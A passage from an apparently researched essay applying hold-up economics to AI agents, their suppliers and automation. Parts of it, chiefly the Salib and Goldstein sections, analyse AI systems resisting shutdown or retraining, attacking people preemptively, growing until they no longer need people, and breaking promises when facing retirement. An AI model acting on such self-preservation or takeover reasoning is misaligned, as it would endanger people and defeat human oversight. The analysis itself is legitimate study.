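The gain of 10 is now the larger figure, so the agent would have to raise the premium to about 3.9 to keep the firm honest. Klein and colleagues point out that the shorter the expected relationship, the higher the premium must be. If the premium needed is too high, the two sides don't trade.

One can infer from their model that a supplier that expects the agent to replace it has more reason to hold the agent up. The agent must then either pay a larger premium or accept the risk of hold-up, and both give it more reason to replace the supplier. These expectations could reinforce each other even if neither side wanted the relationship to end.

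The prospect of replacement reduces the value of future trade to the supplier only if the agent is likely to replace it however well it behaves. A threat to replace it only if it cheats keeps it honest. The supplier's one-time gain from cheating also falls once a substitute exists. If robots could do the maintenance at an extra cost equivalent to 3, the firm could not extract more than 3, and future trade worth 5.1 would be enough to deter it. On this reasoning, the agent is most exposed when people expect a replacement that nobody can yet use.

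The agent also has to estimate correctly how much the supplier would gain from hold-up. In the 1978 account, hold-up happens when the supplier expects to gain more than the customer thinks it will, because the customer then pays too small a premium. Two of the smaller models in Yao and colleagues' experiments misjudged how a simple pricing program would respond to their offers, so not every AI agent would be good at this.

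### When both sides can see the end

A known final period causes a worse problem than an uncertain one. Suppose both sides know that the maintenance contract will end after ten periods. In the tenth, the firm has no future premiums to lose, so it will hold the agent up if it can. The agent knows this and will not rely on the firm in that period. The firm therefore has no future premiums to lose in the ninth period either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. The 20 per cent risk does not cause this unravelling, because there might always be another period. The catering simulation had a fixed end, which may be why GPT-5.6 Sol typically cheated on the last payment.

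A large payment at the end, such as a pension, would give the supplier a reason to behave throughout, but the customer could then refuse to pay it. Klein and colleagues suggest having a continuing third party, such as an escrow agent, hold the money. They also point out that a firm may outlive any one contract. If it can sell its good name or use it with later customers, it still has something to lose in its last period with any one buyer. They think this may partly explain why conglomerates put the same brand on unrelated products.

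A maintenance firm with many customers would therefore be safer for an AI agent than one that works for the agent alone. This protection would weaken if AI agents were about to replace the whole trade, because a good reputation would lose its value once people no longer did the work.

### Deposits, second suppliers and shared stakes

An agent could also ask the supplier for a deposit that the supplier would lose if it broke its word. In the example with the 20 per cent risk, a deposit of 5 would raise what the supplier stands to lose from 5.1 to 10.1, just above the 10 it would gain from a breach. But if the agent held the deposit, it could invent a breach and keep the money. An AI agent acting for itself would therefore need an escrow company willing to take it as a client, which is hard to arrange for a party with no legal standing.

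A supplier can give the same assurance by spending money that it cannot get back if it loses the business. Klein and colleagues describe the American ice-cream chain Tastee-Freez. Its franchisees had to buy all the equipment for making soft ice cream except the patented feeder, which they could only rent, for a dollar a month. The rest of the equipment had little resale value without the feeder, so a franchisee who let quality slip stood to lose most of what he had spent.

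The arrangement also exposed the franchisees, because the chain could threaten to take back the feeder without good cause. A chain normally holds back from such threats because it wants to sell more franchises, and treating its franchisees badly would put off buyers. This matters less once the chain has stopped growing, though the value of its brand still gives it some reason to treat them fairly.

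Investments on both sides can work better, because each side then has something to lose. If two firms buy from each other, the threat of ending both trades deters each from exploiting the other. For example, an AI agent might do the accounts of the company that hosts it. If the company cut off the agent's computing to extract a higher price, it would lose its accountant. This protects the agent only if the company could not quickly replace it.

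Splitting the work between two suppliers gives each one less to lose by holding up the agent. If each gets half the business, each earns a premium of 1, and its future premiums are worth 9 instead of 18. The split therefore protects the agent only if it cuts the one-time gain from a hold-up by more than half. It will do so if the other supplier can quickly take on all the work, but two suppliers that are both at full capacity may be no safer than one.

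Long contracts are still useful for whatever the parties can describe in advance, and the parties can agree to send disputes to an arbitrator, who is usually quicker and cheaper than a court. Yao and colleagues' game showed that an option contract works only if the parties can rule out renegotiation. A long contract also has a last period, and a supplier that doesn't expect a renewal may stop cooperating before then.

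Where courts are weak, people often prefer to trade within a group that punishes cheats together. Klein and colleagues mention members of the same church or country club, and say suppliers of illegal goods are probably another example. AI agents that cannot sue might similarly tell each other which suppliers had cheated and refuse to deal with them, but this would deter a supplier only if AI agents accounted for much of its business.

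### The right to contract, own and sue

An AI agent acting for a principal can already use most of these protections, since the principal can sign contracts and put up money. For an agent acting for itself, most of them depend on a change in the law. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Salib and the philosopher Goldstein argue that advanced AI systems should have the legal right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm done to them. Their main aim is to prevent violent conflict between people and AI, but they rely on the same comparison between a one-time gain and a stream of future trade.

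They have in mind AI systems whose goals conflict with people's, which can plan around what people will do, and which are moderately powerful. That means strong enough to resist human control but not strong enough to defeat people at no cost to themselves. Current law treats an AI system as its owner's property. The owner has good reason to shut down or retrain a system that pursues goals of its own, and the courts and the police would back the owner. The system would therefore have a reason to disable people first, and people would have a reason to act before it does. Salib and Goldstein give the two sides these payoffs:

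| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AI with legal penalties would not help, because it already expects people to shut it down.

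A right not to be shut down would help only in some cases. People could still make the AI work for them, but they would have to give it more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting. This would be worthwhile for them only if they kept more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. Both conditions can be met if the two sides have 5,000 to divide, but Salib and Goldstein show that no division would satisfy both if the payoff from a one-sided attack were 3,999 instead of 5,000.

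A human might give an AI system computing power in return for a new vaccine, leaving both better off. Without a court to enforce the deal, each side would be tempted to take what the other provides and give nothing back. Enforcement makes it better for both to keep the deal, and each then gains 3 from every exchange. The two sides can't rely on a contract not to attack each other, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But they can sign thousands of small contracts, and after 1,667 of them each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

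This calculation leaves out discounting, which Salib and Goldstein say would in general only mean that more exchanges were needed. That is true only if both sides are patient enough. At the discount factor of 0.9 used above, an endless series of gains of 3 is worth 30. For the series to be worth more than 5,000, the factor must be above 0.9994. If the two sides trade every day, they can discount the future by almost 20 per cent a year and still meet this condition. If they trade once a month, they can discount it by only about 0.7 per cent a year. The numbers are only illustrative, but the argument holds only if trade is large or frequent enough relative to what an attacker could seize.

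The calculation also assumes that an attacker gives up everything it has already earned from trade. In an appendix's three-round game, each exchange adds 4 to both sides' payoffs, and attacking a peaceful opponent brings a total of 10. After two exchanges each side has 8, and a third brings its total to 12, which is better than attacking. If the attacker could keep its 8, an attack would bring its total to 18, and the peace would fail in the last round. Only future trade would then deter an attack, as in the 1978 account. Salib and Goldstein accept that in the main version of their game, the two sides will cooperate only if there is no fixed final round.

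Even if trade is worth more than conflict, a side that expects an attack does better to attack first. Salib and Goldstein therefore want the law to grant these rights early, while AI systems are still weak and people could make them work for nothing. People would show that they meant to cooperate by giving up an advantage they could have kept.

### Would people keep their promises?

People could grant these rights and withdraw them later. Salib and Goldstein see this as a serious problem for a right not to be shut down, because people give something up with every such protection. They think promises to respect contracts are more believable because people gain from the trade too. They point out that foreign companies and non-citizens have few political rights, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their property becomes worthless, since that would drive the trade away.

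The comparison is weaker for investments that nobody can move, such as the data centre in the earlier tax example. Klein and colleagues made a similar point in 1978 about private investment in politically unstable countries.

Salib and Goldstein describe a historical case that counts against their argument here. The Portuguese Inquisition targeted wealthy Jewish merchants to extort money from them. It also seized the property of people it convicted, so foreign traders could not recover their loans and became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchant. Portugal suffered, but the Inquisition kept the money, and the king could do little to stop it. The model treats people as a single player who bears all the losses from a broken promise, but a ministry or company that seized an AI agent's property might keep the gain while everyone else bore the loss of trade.

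The proposal would help most against a single supplier. An agent could hold its own money, so it would not need a person who could keep half of it as a fee, and it could sue a supplier that broke a contract. But General Motors had these rights when the Fisher brothers made their demands in 1934. An AI agent with the same rights would still be exposed to the hold-ups that companies already face when their contracts have gaps.

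The right to own property would also let an AI agent buy its suppliers, so the rights that make integration less necessary would make it possible too. Salib and Goldstein want legal duties to go with the rights, such as disclosing how an AI system uses its computing and not investing in weapons or political influence. One possible rule would stop AI systems from getting better at certain tasks that people still do more efficiently. In the 1978 model, such a rule would give human suppliers more to lose by cheating, because they could expect to keep the work for longer. But it would also leave the agent with no substitute to turn to, so a supplier that did cheat could demand more.

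### If AI outgrows human help

Repeated trade protects people and AI agents only while each has something the other wants. Salib and Goldstein concede that trade in resources alone would end once those who valued the resources most owned them, so in the long run people would need to have work to sell.

Their main reply is comparative advantage. Alice, a lawyer, earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300. Doing the return herself would cost Alice $500 in lost fees, so she hires Betty even though Betty is slower. An AI system that could do everything better than people might still pay them to look after its servers if its computing power had a more valuable use.

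Whether an AI system gains from hiring people depends on what it is short of. If it is short of chips, hiring people saves chips, because people don't need them to live. If it is short of energy, people compete with it for that energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that it might then prefer to take the energy and let them starve. They suggest that a more capable system might end the shortage by inventing better power sources.

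Comparative advantage explains why the two sides would trade, but not how they would divide the gain. Alice saves $200 by hiring Betty as her accountant for $300, but if Betty were the only accountant available, she could charge nearly $500. An AI agent that depended on one maintenance crew could lose most of the benefit of hiring it, and would lose more if it had already built its data centre around that crew. So the agent needs competing human suppliers, as well as human work worth buying.

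Salib and Goldstein admit that an AI system might use its rights to grow until it no longer needed to trade. The rights would then have delayed a conflict and made it worse for people. They suggest that people impose duties on AI systems and also keep the ability to make an attack harmful to the attacker, for example by preparing a way to cripple the production of advanced chips.

Guive argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AI systems that owned property under the same laws as people would have a reason to leave human property alone, even if they did not need human work. If a group of them seized people's property, each would have to wonder whether it would be next, and investment and trade would suffer. Guive compares this with Alaska, whose wealth he puts at roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 American states could take that wealth by changing the constitution, and he thinks the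 main reason they do not is that nobody would then feel their property was safe.

The comparison with Alaska has limits, since Alaskans vote and other Americans have relatives there. Guive says the argument also fails if one AI system becomes far stronger than everyone else, or if AI systems can coordinate so well that they need not fear each other. He personally estimates a 5 to 10 per cent chance of a sudden runaway improvement in AI software. His argument fits a world where many AI systems of differing abilities gain power slowly inside the existing economy.

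### Could AI agents hold up people?

An AI agent, or the company behind it, could hold up people who come to rely on it, just as the press owner could hold up the publisher.

Suppose a hospital pays $10,000 a month for an AI agent that handles its bookings, and has spent a year fitting its records and staff routines to that agent. If moving to a rival would cost the equivalent of $4,000 a month, the agent's supplier could raise the price to almost $14,000. The extra money would go to the supplier, so the supplier would be holding up the hospital through its agent. Much of what the agent has learned about the hospital may be the kind of know-how that car makers tried to keep out of their suppliers' hands. The hospital could protect itself by keeping its own copy of the agent's notes and instructions in a form that another company's model could use.

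The value of future customers restrains the company for now, but its position resembles that of the ice-cream chain. While the company is still signing up hospitals, a reputation for raising prices on captive customers would lose it a lot of new business. Once most hospitals have chosen a supplier, it has less to lose. AI suppliers may therefore look more trustworthy while the market is growing quickly than they will be later.

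An AI agent acting for itself would be tempted to break its word if it expected its owner to retire it within a few months, because it would have little future business to lose. A human supplier who is about to lose the work faces the same temptation. An agent with a long future and many customers would have more reason to keep its word.

The law on AI ownership also affects how people can protect themselves from hold-up by AI agents. A hospital that fears hold-up can in principle buy an AI system and run it on its own machines. If AI systems gained the right to choose whom they work for, as Salib and Goldstein propose, the hospital could no longer buy the system's know-how, just as General Motors could not buy the Fisher brothers' skills. People would then have to rely on premiums, deposits and second suppliers.

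## Could AI agents replace the people who supply them?

If the law let AI agents own property, an agent could buy the power plant or chip factory that supplies it. But it would still need the people who know how to run the plant, as General Motors still needed the Fisher brothers after buying their company.

An owner can end this dependence only by having machines do the work. A firm can buy a robot and its software and decide how to use both, but it cannot buy an employee's skill. Automation is therefore the fullest form of vertical integration.

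### When replacement pays

The earlier example of an investor that spends *i* to create a value of 12√*i* shows when this is worth doing. When the supplier owned the equipment and the two sides split the value evenly, the investor gained 9 and the supplier 18, a joint surplus of 27. Now suppose the investor can replace the supplier altogether, at an extra cost *F* over what the supplier spends on the same work. The investor no longer shares the value with anyone, so it spends the best amount, 36, and creates a value of 72. Its gain is:

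72 − 36 − *F* = 36 − *F*

36 − *F* is more than 9 if *F* is below 27. If the supplier's people can't find other work that pays at least what their old work cost them, the supplier ends up with nothing and the joint surplus is also 36 − *F*, which is more than 27 only if *F* is below 9.

| Extra cost of replacement, *F* | Investor's gain if it keeps the supplier | Investor's gain if it replaces the supplier | Change in the joint surplus from replacement |
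|---|---|---|---|
| −4 (machines are cheaper) | 9 | 40 | +13 |
| 6 | 9 | 30 | +3 |
| 15 | 9 | 21 | −6 |
| 30 | 9 | 6 | −21 |

When *F* is 15, the investor gains 12 by replacing the supplier, but the supplier loses 18. The supplier could prevent this by paying the investor 14 to keep it on. The investor would then have 23 instead of the 21 it would get from replacement, and the supplier would keep 4. In general, any payment between 27 − *F* and 18 leaves both sides better off than replacement would. If *F* is below 9, the investor would want more than 18 to keep the supplier, which the supplier cannot afford.

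The payment works only if the agreement binds both sides. Otherwise, the investor could take the 14 and build the machines anyway, or the supplier could try to win the money back in the later bargaining. A single supplier can sign such an agreement, but it is harder for a workforce because each worker would rather the others paid. The workers would need a union or something like it to accept lower pay on everyone's behalf.

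This calculation assumes that the investor has to build the replacement in advance. If it could bring one in after a dispute started, the threat alone would protect it. Without the supplier, the investor would get 12√*i* − 15, leaving only 15 to divide, or 7.5 each. The investor would then spend the full 36 and gain 28.5, the supplier would gain 7.5, and the joint surplus would be 36, the best possible. Nobody would have to pay for the machines. An AI agent that could rent a robot crew at short notice might therefore go on employing people, and on much better terms.

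Buying the equipment first also makes replacement less attractive. In the earlier example, the investor gained 20.25 as the owner, before counting the price of the equipment, and the supplier's people gained 13.5. Replacing those people would benefit the investor only if *F* were below 15.75, and it would raise the joint surplus only if *F* were below 2.25. The gap between these thresholds equals the 13.5 that the supplier's people earn, just as the gap between 27 and 9 equaled the supplier's 18. The more the supplier's people can extract, the wider the range of *F* in which an investor would replace them even though doing so lowers the joint surplus.

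### Do firms automate to escape their workers' demands?

*Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) studies the same kind of waste across the American economy, in jobs that pay more than the worker could earn elsewhere. Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour, her next-best job would pay $20, and a machine can do her work for $25. The firm saves $5 an hour by using the machine, but the economy loses $5 because it spends $25 to free a worker whose time is worth $20 elsewhere.

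Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that, between 1980 and 2016, automation pushed workers out of jobs that paid about 35 per cent more than their next-best option. The savings from automation would have raised productivity by 3 per cent over the period, but the loss of well-paid jobs that were worth keeping offset 60 to 90 per cent of this gain. High wages can have many causes, including licensing rules and pay that firms set high to discourage slacking. The estimate therefore measures the waste from replacing workers who earn more than their next-best wage, whether or not hold-up explains the difference. They note that the waste disappears in models where firms and workers bargain efficiently over jobs as well as pay, as the side payment allows in the example.

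*Institutions, Holdup and Automation* (Presidente, 2022) tests hold-up more directly. In its model, a firm builds its plant, then hires workers and bargains over their pay. The workers get a share of the revenue that remains after subtracting what the firm could recover from the plant if they walked out. Suppose the revenue is 100, the plant costs 60 and the workers' share is 30 per cent. If the firm could recover the whole 60, the workers would get 30 per cent of 40, which is 12, and the firm would keep 28 after the cost of the plant. If it could recover nothing, they would get 30 and the firm would keep 10. A firm that cannot resell its plant therefore has more reason to buy robots, which do not bargain.

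Presidente identified such industries by the share of their equipment spending that went on second-hand machines, since specialised equipment is hard to resell. He compared 18 industries across the richer countries from 1993 to 2015. In industries with high unrecoverable costs, stronger labour institutions were associated with roughly 0.2 to 0.4 more new robots per thousand workers. This held for constitutional labour rights, the strength of employee representation and the share of workers covered by union agreements, although only the result for employee representation was significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The share of workers in a union showed no such relationship.

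The pattern fits the theory, but Presidente says it does not prove causation, because industry averages hide differences between firms. He also found that strong labour institutions were associated with less investment in equipment that needs people to run it. In the model, a firm that cannot do without workers cannot escape their demands, so it invests less. He gives the example of car making, which in highly unionised countries tends to have many robots but relatively little equipment per worker overall.

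### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human had died. To do without human suppliers, it would need chips, the industry that makes and powers them, and robots to build and maintain that industry. Keeping the existing power plants running would not be enough, because growth would eventually require mining quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching chips and constructing new buildings and power sources.

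The definition covers what AI systems do as well as what they can do. If AI systems could run power plants but people still did, the population would not be self-sufficient. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption inside the AI industry by more than a couple of years. She says AI companies can try to integrate vertically into any stage of supply that is slow to automate.

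This gives companies a reason to integrate that isn't in the 1978 theory. A company would buy a chip factory to automate it, even if the factory's owner had never threatened to raise the price. But the company would still depend on the factory's staff until the automation was complete, and the cost has already deterred OpenAI from building its own factories. Cotra's argument is more plausible if AI systems can lower that cost by the time companies try this.

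Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten. Timothy Lee, in his debate with Cotra, gives it a less than 10 per cent chance within twenty years. His median forecast is fifty years, and he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it will never happen.

An AI agent could escape hold-up long before either date, because it has to replace only the suppliers who can hold it up. It could keep buying copper from whichever mine was cheapest and use its own machines for a repair that only one crew knew how to do. Self-sufficiency is much harder, since it also requires replacing all the suppliers who compete with each other.

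### Robot hands and repairs

Lee's first doubt is about robots' bodies. Humanoid robots can walk and dance, but he argues that they are far worse than people at handling objects, because picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force and the human hand is full of touch sensors. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentions the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers do not yet have sensors that can record the signals behind human dexterity. Others reply that different sensors may be good enough, as self-driving cars use radar and lidar to make up for cameras that see less well than human eyes.

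Cotra thinks that robots' limited intelligence is the bigger obstacle. If she is right, better AI could quickly make existing robots useful, but there are very few of them for now. According to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 7,000 humanoids sold in 2025 for industrial and professional use. Many of the buyers were research institutions, or companies that wanted data for training AI models. Carmakers were testing fewer than 100 per plant. According to the Federation's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), most current uses are specialised and often need a person to control the robot remotely.

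Cotra asked Lee whether, once humanoids were good enough, he would extrapolate a trend of production doubling every year. At that rate, sales would grow from 7,000 in 2025 to more than 100 million a year in 2039. Bank of America expects much faster growth at first, to 90,000 humanoids shipped in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, although its count may not cover the same robots as the 7,000 figure. Lee accepts that manufacturing costs fall predictably as output grows, but he thinks that no working prototype exists yet and that getting from one to 100 million or a billion cheap, reliable robots would take 10 to 20 years.

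Lee worries more about repairs. Lower costs from scale do not help if a motor in the robot's elbow wears out after a week and the whole machine has to go back to the factory. A human body can work for decades in many kinds of conditions. He compares the problem to that of Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches on pavements. They worked well when he saw them six years ago, and he expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not common, and Lee suspects the reasons are reliability, maintenance and thin profits.

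A firm that replaces people with robots also gains new suppliers. Presidente argues that ordinary industrial robots create little risk of hold-up because owners can reprogram them, rent them or sell them second-hand. Humanoids do not yet have such a market. The Bulgarian site Таралеж reports in *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят* that Elon Musk described almost all the parts of Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, as new and without an existing supply chain. If an AI agent relied on one make of humanoid, the maker might be harder to replace than the technicians were.

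### What the workers know

Lee also doubts whether AI systems would have the unwritten knowledge needed to run a chip factory after its staff had gone. Cotra replies that companies may train AI systems on these tasks, because automating them would be profitable. Or, Cotra says, AI systems may become so good at learning that they could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

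Some researchers are already trying to give robots this second ability. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 463*, describes ENPIRE, software by researchers at the chip company Nvidia that has robots repeatedly run experiments and learn from them, as AI agents do on computers. Clark calls it a crude self-improvement loop. Trial and error is expensive in a chip factory, though, because the machines cost a lot and a mistake can spoil the product. The method will probably work sooner on cheap tasks that a robot can repeat thousands of times.

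Training an AI system on the workers' knowledge raises a bargaining problem that Cotra does not discuss. The people who know why a machine fails would have to show the system what they do, which would end their value to the factory. They could refuse, or ask for a share of the savings before they began. This reverses the side payment, because here the investor needs the suppliers' help to replace them. A firm might avoid the problem by recording their work over years without telling them why, but it would then learn only what they did while being recorded.

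Lee also questions how much a factory would gain from automating its staff. He thinks most routine work in chip factories is probably automated already, and people are there mainly for when machines break down. Cotra answers that the gain would come from building more factories. Chip makers are not expanding fast enough for AI companies, and American firms that try to bring production home struggle to find people with the right training. If know-how is what limits new factories, a system that had learned it could be copied to each new site, and would be worth much more than the wages it saved at the first one.

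### Mines, cables and the last one per cent

Chip factories are an attractive target for automation because a few sites produce something very valuable. Their supply chain also includes mining, logging, climbing telephone poles to replace cables and crawling under floors to connect them. These jobs are small and scattered around the world. Lee gives the example of a mine in Chile where robots do 99 per cent of the work but somebody still has to be there to do the rest. Collier suggests there would be less incentive to train AI systems to do many of these jobs.

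Cotra expects general-purpose robots to deal with this, just as language models became able to write code, write essays and answer history questions at about the same time after training on a very broad range of text. Lee expects firms to keep buying specialised machines, which are cheaper and easier to repair, and to pair each with a person who brings it parts or fixes it. Firms could then automate 95 to 99 per cent of each job and still employ a great many people as production grew.

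The figures for 2025 look more like Lee's picture. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that the number of industrial robots in use rose by 9 per cent to 5 million. Factories installed more than 600,000 during the year, 59 per cent of them in China. The federation forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, or growth of about 7 per cent a year. That growth is steady but far slower than the yearly doubling that Cotra described. The federation's *Press Releases* (2026) include figures for robot density published in November. South Korea has the highest density, with 1,066 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, or about nine employees per robot. The world average is 152 robots, or about 66 employees per robot.

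These numbers are a weak guide to sudden change, since they mostly count older kinds of robot, and more capable AI systems could make each robot more useful without adding to the total. There are also early signs of the loop that Cotra has in mind. Rzeczpospolita's *Świat bije rekord robotyzacji. Polska przełamała niekorzystny trend* (2026) mentions a factory opened by the Chinese company UBTech in which humanoid robots assemble other humanoids. However, assembly is only one stage of production, and the robots' chips, motors and metals still have to be supplied.

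Partial automation can also give the people who remain more bargaining power. An op-ed in the Taipei Times (2026) argues that if AI speeds up the early stages of medical research, human work will move to the remaining bottlenecks, such as clinical trials and manufacturing. Suppose a plant brings in $300 a day and cannot run without its owner and two technicians, each with a different skill. If the three split the money equally, as in Hart and Moore's yacht example, each gets $100. If a machine replaces one technician, the owner and the other technician get $150 each, before the owner pays for the machine. The remaining technician gets more because his threat to leave now gives him a claim to half the money instead of a third.

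### When AI directs the people

Full self-sufficiency is the last of several stages, and Cotra thinks earlier ones may matter more for policy. In one, AI systems have the know-how and direct a small human workforce through cameras and earpieces. Cotra asked Lee whether a thousand unskilled people might be enough. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions, because the jobs are so scattered, but that the arrangement could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and she would like researchers to work out the real number and track it.

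The risk of hold-up would depend more on what these people know than on how many of them there are. Someone who follows instructions through an earpiece has no special skill to withhold, and a new person could replace him the same day. The AI system, or the company that owns it, would depend on human labour but not on any particular person. People could still act together to raise the price of their labour, and Lee hopes they would not tolerate the arrangement at all.

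Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, proposes another set of stages for any industry. An industry reaches the first, adequacy, when machines could produce something, however little, without people. If people stopped farming today, output would fall to zero, because tractors do not drive themselves to the fields and decide what to plant. An industry reaches parity when losing the AI systems would slow it more than losing all the people, and supremacy when removing the people would raise output. Cotra applies these stages to AI research and to AI production, which includes everything from chips to power plants. She thinks AI research is close to adequacy and expects production to reach it later.

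In the equipment example, adequacy corresponds to the point at which the investor's outside option rises above zero. Until then, an AI agent would have nothing if all its human suppliers refused together. Afterwards, it could still operate without them, though poorly, and every improvement would reduce what they could demand. The agent would gain bargaining power well before replacing people became worthwhile.

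### Cost and scarcity

Firms had many reasons to automate before anyone worried about AI agents, and most have nothing to do with hold-up. The International Federation of Robotics attributes the demand for robots to high wages, labour shortages, ageing populations, governments' wish for secure supply chains, and better and cheaper technology. A firm that can hire as many workers as it likes at the going wage will still buy a machine that does the work for less.

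Scarcity has the same effect. The technology newsletter Stratechery reports that C. C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said on an earnings call that AI companies were short of chips rather than power. If chip factories cannot find enough trained staff, AI companies have reason to pay for automated factories, even if every worker in the industry asks only for the normal wage. Most of Cotra's predictions follow from these two motives, and her forecast does not mention hold-up.

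Hold-up would still affect when replacement happens. *F* falls as machines improve. In the example, an investor with no fear of hold-up would wait until *F* was below zero, when machines cost less than people. An investor who expects to lose half the value to the supplier would switch as soon as *F* fell below 27. When *F* is between 0 and 27, hold-up is the reason for automating, and when it is above 9, automating leaves the two sides worse off in total.

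How much this matters depends on how fast *F* falls, which Cotra and Lee disagree about. If AI systems learn to do most physical work within ten years, *F* may fall from 27 to zero so quickly that hold-up speeds up replacement by only a year or two. If Lee is right that repairs and unwritten knowledge will keep robots expensive for decades, *F* may stay between the two figures for a long time in some jobs, and fear of hold-up could then decide whether people keep those jobs. In the many jobs where *F* stayed above 27, fear of hold-up would make no difference, and the investor would go on sharing the value with the people it could not afford to replace.
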